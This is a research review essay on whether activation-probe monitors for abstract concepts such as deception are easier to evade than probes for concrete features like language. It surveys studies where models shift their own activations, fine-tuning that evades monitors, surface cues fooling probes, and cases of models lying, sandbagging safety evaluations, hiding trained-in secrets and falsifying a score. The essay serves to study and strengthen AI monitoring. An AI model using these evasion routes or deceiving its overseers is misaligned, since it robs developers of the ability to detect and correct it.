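# Are Monitors of Abstract Concepts Inside AI Models Easier to Evade than Monitors of Concrete Features?

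## How activation probes work and what "abstract" can mean

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and outputs a score for one property, such as the truth of a statement, the language of a reply or a user's intention to break into a computer system. Developers use probes as monitors because they add little computation to what the model has already done. Google has put probes for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

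Many of the properties that safety researchers most want to detect are abstract. Deception, for example, includes forged invoices, false excuses and misleading charts, and no particular word appears in all of them. Concrete features, such as being in Finnish or containing HTML, are visible in the text itself. Researchers have not settled whether monitors for abstract concepts are easier to evade than monitors for concrete features, and the question is harder to answer because people use "abstract" in at least four ways.

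### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, such as "guit" and "ar" (*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, 2025). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for each token, and these vectors are called activations.

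The usual picture of how the layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models) connect comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the step for one token is

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ. Attention, which copies information from other tokens, adds a(ℓ), and a small network that works on one token at a time adds m(ℓ). What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 entries, so a 2,000-token text produces about 262 million numbers across all layers.

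A single entry of the vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A direction is therefore a more useful unit. It is a vector of length one, and projecting the activations onto it gives a score. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is the sum of what the original token and each earlier layer wrote along the direction. Anything written at right angles to the direction contributes nothing, so the activations can change a great deal in other ways without changing the score.

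### From labelled examples to an alarm

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. To build a probe of ambition, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two texts on each template, one that implied ambition and one that did not. They then used a second prompt to label every text again and kept only the pairs whose two labels differed. In one pair, Jake announces confidently that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts with certainty that she needs the followers to see something. They also removed every pair that contained "ambition", "aspire" or a related form. The finished set has 11,854 examples.

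The next step is to run each example through the model, record the vector h at a chosen layer, and fit a linear score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the commonest method of fitting, turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. The alternative is to take the difference of the class means. If μ₊ is the average vector of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, then w = μ₊ − μ₋, and setting b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the boundary midway between the two.

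These methods can find different directions in the same data, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and that something unrelated to truth, such as sentence length, adds c·(1, 1) to each, with c anywhere from −3 to 3. The difference of means is (2, 0), the direction along which truth moves the activations, but the scores of true and false statements overlap on it because c varies more than truth does. Logistic regression instead finds (1, −1), where c cancels out, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1. This direction separates the classes perfectly, but it is 45 degrees from the direction of truth.

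On real data, the two methods tend to differ little in accuracy. Marks and Tegmark found them about equally accurate, but the directions found by difference of means had more causal influence on the model's output. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to recognise deceptive responses and reports 0.923 for difference of means and 0.943 for logistic regression in one comparison. The choice of method may matter more for evasion than for accuracy. In the toy case, shifting the activations along (1, 1) changes one probe's score but not the other's, although both probes are labelled "truth".

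A text has many tokens and therefore many vectors, so the builder also needs a rule for combining them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens, so that a short harmful passage would not be missed in a long input. For the ambition probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues, the mean did better than the last token at most layers on texts of one to three sentences. In stories of 32 sentences, however, the last-token score rose and fell as ambition came and went, while the running mean stopped following these changes.

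Some newer probes replace the plain linear score with a small neural network. Any probe becomes a monitor once someone sets a threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its probe to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

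### Two measures of a monitor

AUROC, the most widely reported measure, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of positive examples the probe catches when its threshold is set so that 1% of negative examples trigger an alarm.

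The two can diverge widely. Take 10,000 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones, which makes a million harmful–harmless pairs, and allow 100 false alarms.

| | Harmful replies that outscore every harmless one | The other harmful replies | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 20 | 80, each outscored by 500 harmless replies | 0.96 | 20% |
| Probe B | 96 | 4, each outscored by all 10,000 | 0.96 | 96% |

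Probe A ranks 20 × 10,000 + 80 × 9,500 = 960,000 pairs correctly, which gives the 0.96. But its threshold has to be just below the hundredth-highest harmless score, and 80 of the harmful replies score lower than that, so 100 of its 120 alarms are false.

Now suppose that some pressure slightly lowers the scores of Probe B's 96 detected replies, so that 200 harmless replies outscore each of them. AUROC falls only from 0.96 to 0.94, while recall at 1% false positives falls from 96% to zero. An experimenter who reported only AUROC would describe the monitor as almost intact, even though it no longer catches anything at its working threshold.

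Real monitors show milder forms of the same gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text to detect high-stakes inputs. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of these inputs at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another monitor, for detecting when AI agents follow an attacker's planted instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases at the 5% setting, though Gao considers that test too small to support a conclusion.

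Low false-alarm rates are generally hard to verify with small tests. By the formula Gao uses, certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 1% rate takes 299. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a 1% probability, the chance of at least one during the task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

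AUROC still has its uses. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how different types of lie appear in activations, prefers it for testing whether honest and deceptive states are separable at all, but acknowledges that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives. Evasion concerns monitors in use, so recall at a low false-positive rate is more informative when researchers report it.

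### Four meanings of "abstract"

Abstract concepts are most commonly distinguished from concrete ones by their breadth. Abdelwahab and colleagues treat a concept as having a set of features that determine what belongs to it, and informally define a high-level abstract concept as "one that implies broader abstractions that encompass multiple entities". Their examples are ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and deception would also fit. The definition is workable but loose. People can write about anything in Finnish, so Finnish covers more situations than envy does. It still seems low-level because all Finnish text shares features that are visible on the page.

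Distance from the wording is a separate property. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for human concepts. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) distinguishes how general a category is from how much people can perceive its members with their senses. Furniture is a general category, but people can see and touch its members, which they can't do with justice. Across 13,518 English nouns, the correlation between specificity and concreteness was only about 0.26 to 0.36, depending on the measure. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025) repeats two examples from the literature on metaphor: "black oak" is more specific than "tree" and just as concrete, while "ponder" is more specific than "think" and just as abstract.

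For a language model, the closest counterpart to being perceptible is being present in the tokens. HTML tags appear directly in the text, whereas an intention to mislead has to be inferred from how a reply's claims relate to the rest of the conversation. Gao notes that activations are a fixed function of the model's input, so they cannot contain any information about a case that the full input lacks. A property's distance from the wording therefore depends on how much computation is needed to derive it from the tokens, not on any added information.

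A broad concept can still be closely tied to the wording of a particular data set. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token vectors before any layer had processed them, so the averages carried no information about word order or context. A probe on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy, even though no example named it. A last-token probe fifteen layers later reached 91%. Evidently, the vocabulary that appears alongside ambition was nearly enough to detect it. Such vocabulary is a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that accompanies a concept in the training data but is not the concept itself. A monitor intended for an abstract concept may therefore track word choice instead. This possibility is relevant to deception probes such as those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025.

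In another usage, a direction is "abstract" if it has a human meaning. Any direction gives a readout, a number computed from the activations. The direction can be chosen at random, or it can be a principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In this usage, a readout is "low-level" if it has no name, so deception and Finnish both count as abstract because people can name them.

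Even so, a readout with a clear meaning can be a blend of readouts that have none. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced Llama-3-8B's 4,096-entry activation vector to 80 principal components, which they computed from the book templates without reference to ambition. At the last layer, a probe for ambition on those 80 components was 88% accurate, compared with 92% for a probe on the full vector. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, may occupy several dimensions.

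The last use of "abstract" refers to layer depth. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews research finding that early layers carry features such as the number of letters or words. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes two phases, one that builds abstraction and one that shifts towards predicting the next token. Deception probes fit this pattern. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that these probes performed close to chance in early layers, best in middle layers and slightly worse towards the end.

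Depth is an unreliable guide to abstraction, however. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but meant something else. At every depth, the model represented some sentences as closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase, though the problem eased in later layers. The exact token was hardest to recover in the middle of the network, easier further on, and harder again near the end. A probe on a deep layer may therefore still respond largely to words rather than meaning.

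A concept can be abstract in one of these senses but not another, so the answer to the question about evasion may depend on which sense is meant. If a model can shift its activations more readily along a nameable direction than along a random one, that doesn't show whether deception is easier to hide than Finnish, since both have names. Similarly, a deception probe might be easy to evade because it depends on vocabulary, not because deception is a broad concept. A probe for a narrow topic could have the same weakness.

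### Evasion and plain failure

In the strict sense, a monitor is evaded when pressure against it lowers its score while the behaviour it monitors stays the same. If the score for deception falls because the model has stopped deceiving people, the monitor is working correctly. If it falls because the input is unlike the monitor's training data, the monitor has failed because of distribution shift, not evasion. Kramár and colleagues saw this kind of failure when probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, even without an adversary. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines a similar problem in medical question answering, where the style, specialty or source of the text changes.

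The distinction affects how to read a comparison between abstract and concrete targets. No training set covers every form of deception, so a deception probe may lose accuracy on any unfamiliar material. If its recall drops from 90% to 50% under pressure, and from 90% to 60% on new variations of the same kind of text produced without that pressure, only ten of the forty lost points count as evidence of evasion. The other thirty reflect poor coverage rather than the effect of the pressure, though they are still a practical danger because an adversary can look for the conditions under which a monitor fails.

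A probe that detects attacks well may still be easy to evade. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their company's model and estimated that their probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers cannot adjust to the probe in a replay, so the estimate does not cover attackers who can.

Pressure against a monitor has three sources. The first is people, who can craft inputs designed to keep the score low while still getting what they want. Kramár and colleagues state that their improvements do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The second is training, which changes the model's weights, so a probe fitted to the old activations may no longer suit the new ones. Developers may apply this pressure without intending to. The third is the model's ability to change its own activations on instruction or in response to feedback while its weights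 stay fixed. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) studies this ability. These sources can combine, as when a user's prompt instructs the model to alter its own activations.

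## Three answers to the question

Monitors of abstract concepts could be easier to evade than monitors of concrete features because a model can shift a concept it can name. They could instead be harder to evade because abstract concepts occupy much of the model's activity and the model needs them. A third possibility is that abstraction itself doesn't matter and a monitor's resistance depends on how its developers built it. Most of the works behind these answers address related questions, so the full arguments have to be pieced together from them.

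### Easier: a model can shift what it can name

The case for "easier" has four premises:

1. A concept that people can name tends to have its own direction in the activations.
2. A model can shift its activations along that direction more readily than along one with no human meaning.
3. A probe for the concept reads that direction, or one close to it.
4. The shift leaves the model's behaviour as it was.

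If all four are true, the model can evade the probe.

The second premise comes from the neurofeedback experiments in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. Models could control a direction more easily if it had a meaning people can understand, or if their activations varied a lot along it. The paper concludes that oversight "should focus on directions that are less controllable by LLMs".

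In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) suggest why names might matter. For each token in the vocabulary of Claude, Anthropic's language model, they computed the direction in which a small push does most, on average over a thousand prompts, to make the model say that token, now or later. They call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. Claude could change its J-space activity on request. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became the strongest reading, although the sentence did not mention fruit. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that Claude "has trouble modulating patterns not in the J-space". Words for abstract concepts also appear in the J-space.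 During an audit before release, "manipulation" appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score.

"Finnish" is a name too, so the finding about named directions does not by itself show that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the text keeps concrete features active. A model writing in Finnish reads its own Finnish tokens as it goes, and each one adds information about Finnish to the residual stream. To lower a Finnish probe's score, the model would have to counteract that input. A forged invoice can match an honest one word for word, so the tokens do much less to keep a deception score high. The premise is plausible, but it does not follow from the finding about named directions and needs its own test.

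In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) also answers "easier", but for a different reason. He argues that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". Whether deceiving people would serve an AI's goals is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts may end up exploiting this one. In his example, an AI sends instructions to a laboratory run by people, and its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that resembles deception. The operators review long instructions, which causes delays. The AI cannot think about avoiding review, so it restates the delays as a general search problem, and the solution happens to get around the reviewers. The learned detector of deception is not triggered, because it has never been applied to problems in that form. Extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games. Soares calls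 the story unlikely and offers it only as an illustration.

The two arguments that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade rest on opposite assumptions about the model. One assumes that the model represents deception as a single thing and can weaken that representation. In Soares's story, no part of the process represents deception, so a probe has nothing to detect. A probe for Finnish would not have this problem, since every Finnish reply contains Finnish.

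### Harder: the concept is spread out and the model needs it

The argument that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade has two premises. The first is that an abstract concept is spread across many features (separate properties that researchers can identify in the activations), so a model would have to suppress most of them to lower a probe's score. The second is that the model uses the concept to carry out the monitored behaviour, so suppressing the concept would disrupt the behaviour, and the lower score would not count as evasion.

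Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, come close to stating the first premise. Their benchmark tests control over concrete concepts such as bread. In discussing its limitations, they write that safety-relevant representations such as deception "might be more distributed and therefore harder to control". They did not test this conjecture.

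A concept spread across many features gives more protection when it is spread evenly. Suppose that ten features add up to a score of 10 and that the alarm goes off above 4.5. If each feature contributes 1, the model has to suppress six of them to avoid the alarm. If two features contribute 3 each and the other eight contribute 0.5 each, suppressing those two is enough. Something like the uneven case may occur in practice. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified ten main deception features, and two of them, concerned with secrecy and obscuring information, had far more connections than the rest.

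*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) defends the second premise more firmly. It concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when nobody will catch it, or that makes up plausible excuses, has to keep its story consistent across many situations. The team thinks this probably requires a strong internal representation both of the truth and of the fact that the model is deceiving someone. It calls internal representations "load-bearing", meaning that suppressing them tends to damage the model's capabilities. However, the paper compares probes with monitors that read text, and does not compare deception with concrete targets.

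A model presumably needs some representation of Finnish to write Finnish, so "harder" follows only if the need is greater for abstract concepts. Anthropic's experiments give some indirect support for this. When researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. They also replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. It therefore didn't need the J-space pattern for Spanish to write Spanish, although it did need patterns of this kind for multi-step reasoning. If planning a deception resembles multi-step reasoning, hiding it should impair a model's performance more than hiding the language it is writing in. But the researchers made these changes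 from outside, and a model might not be able to make them itself.

The J-space supports both sides because the patterns Claude can change most easily are also the ones its reasoning depends on. Adding a thought about oranges while copying a sentence is a different task from removing a thought that Claude's current plan relies on.

The premise about need also applies to only some deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from animal research that distinguishes instinctive deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception based on a belief about what another will think, such as a poker player's bluff. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. It does not need to represent Alice's beliefs, and Smith and colleagues expect simpler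 deception of this kind to rely on separate mechanisms with little in common. The argument for "harder" is therefore strongest for deliberate, strategic deception, which is also the kind that worries safety researchers most.

### Abstraction is the wrong variable

The remaining answer is that ease of evasion depends on the particular probe. This view has no single proponent and draws on several lines of research into why probes succeed or fail. A probe's weaknesses come from what it learned in training, how many independent signals it uses, which layer it reads and how it combines tokens, all of which can vary while the concept stays the same. For example, a cookery probe may be easy to evade if every recipe in its training data contained the word "tablespoon", while a deception probe may hold up well if its training data covered many kinds of lie.

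Probes for the same concept can perform very differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the rule for combining tokens. Using the best single probe for every kind of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to particular kinds could have raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked the matches after seeing the results.

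Other choices matter too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), deception probes restricted to a few principal components did almost as well on three unfamiliar data sets as probes trained on those sets. Kramár and colleagues found that even the random starting values of a probe's training matter enough to justify training many copies and keeping the best. Kowalski and colleagues found that control was concentrated in the deeper half of the network, and they suggest placing probes in layers outside that range.

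Most of this research measures accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than resistance to evasion. It also compares probes for one target at a time, so it shows that construction matters greatly but not whether abstraction also matters. Abstraction might itself cause poor construction. If no data set can cover every form of deception, deception probes will tend to rely on surface cues more than language probes do, and developers would still have reason to prefer concrete targets. The strong form of the claim that abstraction is the wrong variable holds only if abstract and concrete probes are equally hard to evade when their training data, layers and pooling rules are equally good.

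### Where the answers part

The arguments for "easier" and "harder" both depend on a probe labelled "deception" detecting deception. If it mostly detects wording, a change of wording can lower the score regardless of what the model represents. If deception probes fail when the wording changes, and topic probes with equally narrow training data fail just as badly, that would favour the "wrong variable" answer. A probe can also detect a real internal state that only sometimes accompanies the behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes two equally hostile models, only one of which the probes caught. They missed the other because its rationalisations "lack the internal conflict signal probes rely on", not because it had learned to hide that signal.

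The answers also differ over how the model represents a concept. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, notes two possibilities raised by recent research: different forms of deception may have different representations, or deception may lie along many directions at once. If it lies along many directions, a monitor would still have other signals if one failed, which favours "harder". If each form has its own representation, a probe would miss any form absent from its training data, which favours "wrong variable". If every form shared a single direction, one shift would hide them all, which favours "easier".

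There may also be no common direction. Refusal appears to have one, but in the discussion of *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025), one participant warns against assuming that every state of interest does. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, without any internal feature for "discovered attack". If deception in language models works like this, Soares's argument for "easier" becomes much stronger.

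A changed score does not prove that a model controls its activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three explanations. The model may learn from feedback which sentences get the desired score, it may draw on its own activations to choose sentences, or it may change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. The paper points out that any writer can move a readout with a clear meaning, such as sentiment, just by learning which sentences to write. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to the experiments behind the claim that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade, which is that an outsider could have worked out the target from the prompt.

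The most useful tests therefore keep the text fixed. A model should be able to lower a deception score further than a score for bread or Finnish if monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade, and less far if they are harder. If the difference disappears when researchers match the layers and how much activations normally vary along each direction, abstraction did not cause it.

Even a successful shift may be only partial. In the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, a median of 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector lay in the J-space. If an activation lies exactly along that vector and a model can erase only the J-space part, the score of a probe reading the whole vector would fall by only 6–7%. A developer could then monitor an abstract concept through the part the model has trouble moving, and how abstract the concept is would be a poor guide to how easy the monitor is to evade.

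The last dispute concerns training. Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors. The open questions are how much worse this makes models at their tasks, and whether that depends on what the monitor detects. FAR.AI's team argues that models have difficulty learning entirely new representations in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If "harder" is right, a deception score should stay high when a model is trained to evade the monitor, or fall only as the model gets worse at its task. If "easier" is right, the score should fall with less damage to task performance than a score for Finnish would. The old probe might also fail while a new one, fitted to the retrained model with the same labels, works, which would mean that the model still represents the concept. If probes for concrete features failed in the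 same way and to the same degree, that would favour "wrong variable".

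## Whether probes for abstract concepts read the concept or the wording

People name a probe after the difference they meant to put between its two sets of training examples, but training only finds a direction along which the two sets differ. If the deceptive examples used to train a deception probe are also longer, more dramatic or more often in the voice of a character than the honest ones, the probe may detect any of those properties, and its accuracy on similar examples will not show which property it detects.

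### How a probe picks up a surface cue

A small example with the difference-of-means method shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that every reply in a training set is either a lie (c = 1) or honest (c = −1), and that the model is either speaking as a fictional character (q = 1) or not (q = −1). Lying moves the activations by 1 along one direction, and playing a character moves them by 3 along a perpendicular direction. If all the lies in the training set come from characters and none of the honest replies do, the probe's weights point along (1, 3), and a new reply gets the score

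s = c + 9q

The cue moves the activations three times as far as the concept does, and its weight in the probe is also three times as large, so it counts nine times as much in the score. The probe classifies every training example correctly, but it misclassifies a lie told outside a role, which scores 1 − 9 = −8, and an honest line spoken in a role, which scores −1 + 9 = 8. Logistic regression would find the same direction here, because the training examples all sit at two points on opposite sides of zero.

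Adding training examples that break the pattern helps, but how much depends on the method. If one in ten replies of each kind goes against the pattern, the difference of means shifts only to (1, 2.4) and the score to c + 7.2q, which still follows the cue. Logistic regression can do better, because a probe that relies on the cue now gets some of its training examples wrong. But someone has to think of the cue before they can collect such examples.

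For a concrete feature, the builder of a probe can usually keep other differences out of the training text. A Finnish probe can be trained on the same articles in Finnish and in English, which removes differences of topic, and an HTML probe can be trained on the same pages with and without their tags.

Deception is harder to match in this way. To collect examples, researchers have to induce deception, perhaps by telling a model to lie or giving it a reason to, and each method leaves its own traces. Because the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and true in another, researchers can match the words exactly. But the surrounding conversations then have to differ, and attention carries information from them into the activations of the matched words.

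### Strong results on lies, false alarms on honest text

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained the deception probes that much of the later research examines. They used two training sets for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of Llama-3-8B. The first contains factual statements under a system prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive. They cut each statement off shortly before its end, so that it could still turn out true or false. The second contains simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie, such as an athlete with a swollen ankle who wants a strict coach to let them play.

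Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. These tests are more demanding than held-out examples from the training sets, because a probe that had learned only the wording of those sets should have done poorly on insider trading. Even so, the researchers judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

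At least one of the recall figures was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold from single-token scores, although the probe compares the average score across a reply's tokens with that threshold. When they set the threshold from averaged scores instead, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC figures.

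Another weakness is that the 1% false-alarm rate comes from chats that have nothing to do with deception, whereas a monitor in use will also have to handle jokes, fiction and honest discussion of lies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the same probes on text that resembles deception but misleads nobody. When the model completed factual statements sarcastically or played a game of "wrong answers only", both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of its replies. Another test used replies in the voice of a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs, such as that human eyes can see evil spirits. The probe trained on role-playing flagged 96% of these replies, and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%.

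Gupta and colleagues also gave the model harmless tasks using deceptive lines from the role-playing data, asking it to recite them as an actor, paraphrase them, or translate them into Spanish. The probes flagged at least 87% of the recitals, but fewer than 36% of the paraphrases and translations. A probe for the intention to deceive should have given low scores on all three tasks, and a probe for deceptive content should have given high ones. The results suggest that the probes respond to particular wording or to the framing of a performance.

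However, some of the paraphrases and translations came with helpful remarks, such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", which may have lowered the scores because the probes average over the whole reply. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold for other probes or models. But they note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that the probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

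### Harmful requests and how people phrase them

Probes for harmful requests also depend on phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same data sets, but their accuracy on harmful requests from two other collections ranged from 0% to 43.4%.

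Those two collections contain only harmful requests, so the low figures are the share of requests that the probes caught at a fixed boundary. The probes might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones but put the boundary in the wrong place. AUROC would have distinguished a misplaced boundary from a complete failure.

The follow-up experiments give better evidence of what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases nearly matched the probes on familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the sentence pattern, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63–92% of the resulting requests as harmful. When the researchers rephrased these harmless requests to remove the pattern as well, the probes correctly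 classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Single words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

The models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a request was harmful. Three of them answered correctly for 96.5–100% of the requests in each collection. They could therefore tell which requests were harmful, but the probes did not pick up that ability. Using a deeper layer did not help, since probes on the first, middle and last layers all missed more than half of the harmful requests from an unfamiliar collection.

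It is less clear how much this reveals about abstract concepts in particular. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could separate them by any difference in style between the collections. Wang and colleagues' results show that poorly matched sets of examples produce a shallow probe, but they did not test a concrete feature using examples with the same flaw.

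### From one kind of lie to another

A deception probe that mainly detects how researchers produced its training examples should fail on deception that arises another way. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had done so. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of deceptive replies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

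| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |

The probes transferred fairly well in both directions, which is evidence that they detect more than the instruction to lie. But transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies was weaker, and the figure in the table comes from the best combination of token positions. Transfer may have been weaker in that direction because spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it can also detect the more obvious kind. Luikham also suggests that errors in the judge's labels may have made the probes trained on spontaneous lies less likely to rely on quirks of their setting.

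Transfer was much worse when the probes classified the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples identified 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous examples identified 92.5% and 77.1%, respectively.

Luikham also changed the model's activations while it was writing. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction made 97% of spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though few scenarios produced fabrications. The model therefore seems to use something common to instructed and spontaneous lying. However, the best directions for changing behaviour came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.60, so a direction can influence deception without being a good monitor of it.

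Probes on smaller models have produced worse results. A forum post reports tests on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three deception data sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. AUROC averaged 0.88 to 0.91 when the training and test examples came from the same data set, but 0.468 when they came from different ones. The small models were reading replies that a 70-billion-parameter model had written, and the data sets differed in format, with free dialogue in one and multiple-choice answers in another. The drop may therefore be due to differences in format as much as differences in the deception itself, and it does not show that probes on the larger model would fail too.

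Lies appear to be easier to detect in more capable models, at least when a prompt encourages the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions, using 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. All four of their detectors, including a probe built the same way as the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tended to do better on more capable models.

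Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two models from Alibaba's Qwen family to hide facts and habits. One version assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when she asks for a French translation of a sentence about herself, but if she asks about her gender, it denies having any information about it. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, it states that it knows her gender and should deny knowing it.

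On the fine-tuned models, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, but its threshold separated them barely better than chance. The probe evidently had trouble with this style of lying even when the model had not been fine-tuned. When the researchers put the secret about gender into a system prompt for the original model, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.5 and its AUROC was 0.68.

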